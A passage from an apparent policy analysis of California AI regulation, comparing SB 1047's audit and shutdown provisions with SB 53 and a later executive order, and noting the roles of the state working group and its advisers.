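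These events give some support to the objection about delay. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and the means to shut a model down. Under Newsom's order, the state has until May 2027 just to publish the application procedures for verification organizations, and in November 2026 the shutdown power was still a recommendation. But the working group had called for outside evaluation in June 2025, and the legislature and the governor enacted SB 53 without requiring it. The group bears more responsibility for the lack of a shutdown requirement, which was not among its eight principles.

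The governor's office named four experts as advisers on the new recommendations, and Chayes was not one of them. One of the four, Alondra Nelson, had co-written the *Science* article, and another, Gillian Hadfield, had reviewed the draft of the California report. A limited search found no public comment by Chayes in 2026 on these proposals, CalCompute or federal limits. It also found no comment on SB 53 that she made alone.
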